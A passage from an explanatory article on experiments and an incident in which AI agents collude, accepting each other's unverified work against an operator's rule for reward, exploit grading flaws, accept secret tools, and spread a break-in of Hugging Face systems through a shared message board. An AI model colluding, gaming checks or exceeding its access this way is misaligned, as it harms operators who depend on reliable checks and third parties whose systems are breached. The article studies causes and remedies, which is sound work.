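Replacing one partner stopped the pair from colluding only when there was no reward. Without the reward, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the old partner still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, the newcomer also learned to accept unverified work. With GPT-6-Luna, collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of the 30 runs that kept one old partner and in 2 of the 15 runs with two new agents. It often returned even when the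 newcomer was a different model.

Cahyono took pairs of agents that had mostly rejected each other's work and changed the rule to allow summaries. Nearly all of them immediately began accepting the work, so the agents could adapt to a new rule and weren't simply repeating themselves. But after learning that a summary was good enough, they didn't return to the old rule when the reward stopped.

Making the rule possible to follow was the most effective remedy. Once full logs fitted into the messages, agents that had colluded accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, which suggests that they had no settled wish to cheat the operator. The operator's rule had conflicted with its reward, and many employees in that position would take the same shortcut. The operator still bears a risk, because a summary can omit a fault that the full log would reveal.

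### How much depends on the incentives

Impossible demands played a large part in both Cahyono's experiment and the attack on Hugging Face. Among its 898 ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI found 198 that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing such tasks, or giving agents credit for saying a task can't be done, should prevent some of this behaviour. But finding them all won't be easy. OpenAI says it can't ensure that every training problem has a proper solution, and ordinary work also includes deadlines and rules that nobody can meet.

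Impossible tasks can't explain why so many models accepted the secret tools, since those agents could have played fairly. In all three settings, though, the agents' scores didn't count the interests of whoever stood to lose. So we can't tell from these experiments how the same agents would have behaved if their objective had included the other players' interests or the operator's need for reliable checks.

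A shared record of other agents' success also helped rule-breaking spread or last. In the attack, this record was the message board, and in Cahyono's experiment it was the saved history. Google DeepMind's mathematics agents learned of a flaw in their grading program through a common library. Chen's agents mostly copied how their group treated outsiders, which is consistent with this pattern. Erasing the record ended the collusion in Cahyono's experiment, but it would also erase everything useful the agents had learned.

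Compared with the experiments, the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence that such harm can happen outside a game, because the victim was real and nobody had set out to tempt the agents. But it is poor evidence of how often such harm will happen, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it uses in its products and had given some agents far more time to work than customers' agents get. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its product software and instructions could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems during ExploitGym tasks.

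That would be a large improvement, but the rate for a single agent can understate the danger from a group. On 11 July, one agent's discovery brought in hundreds of others within hours.
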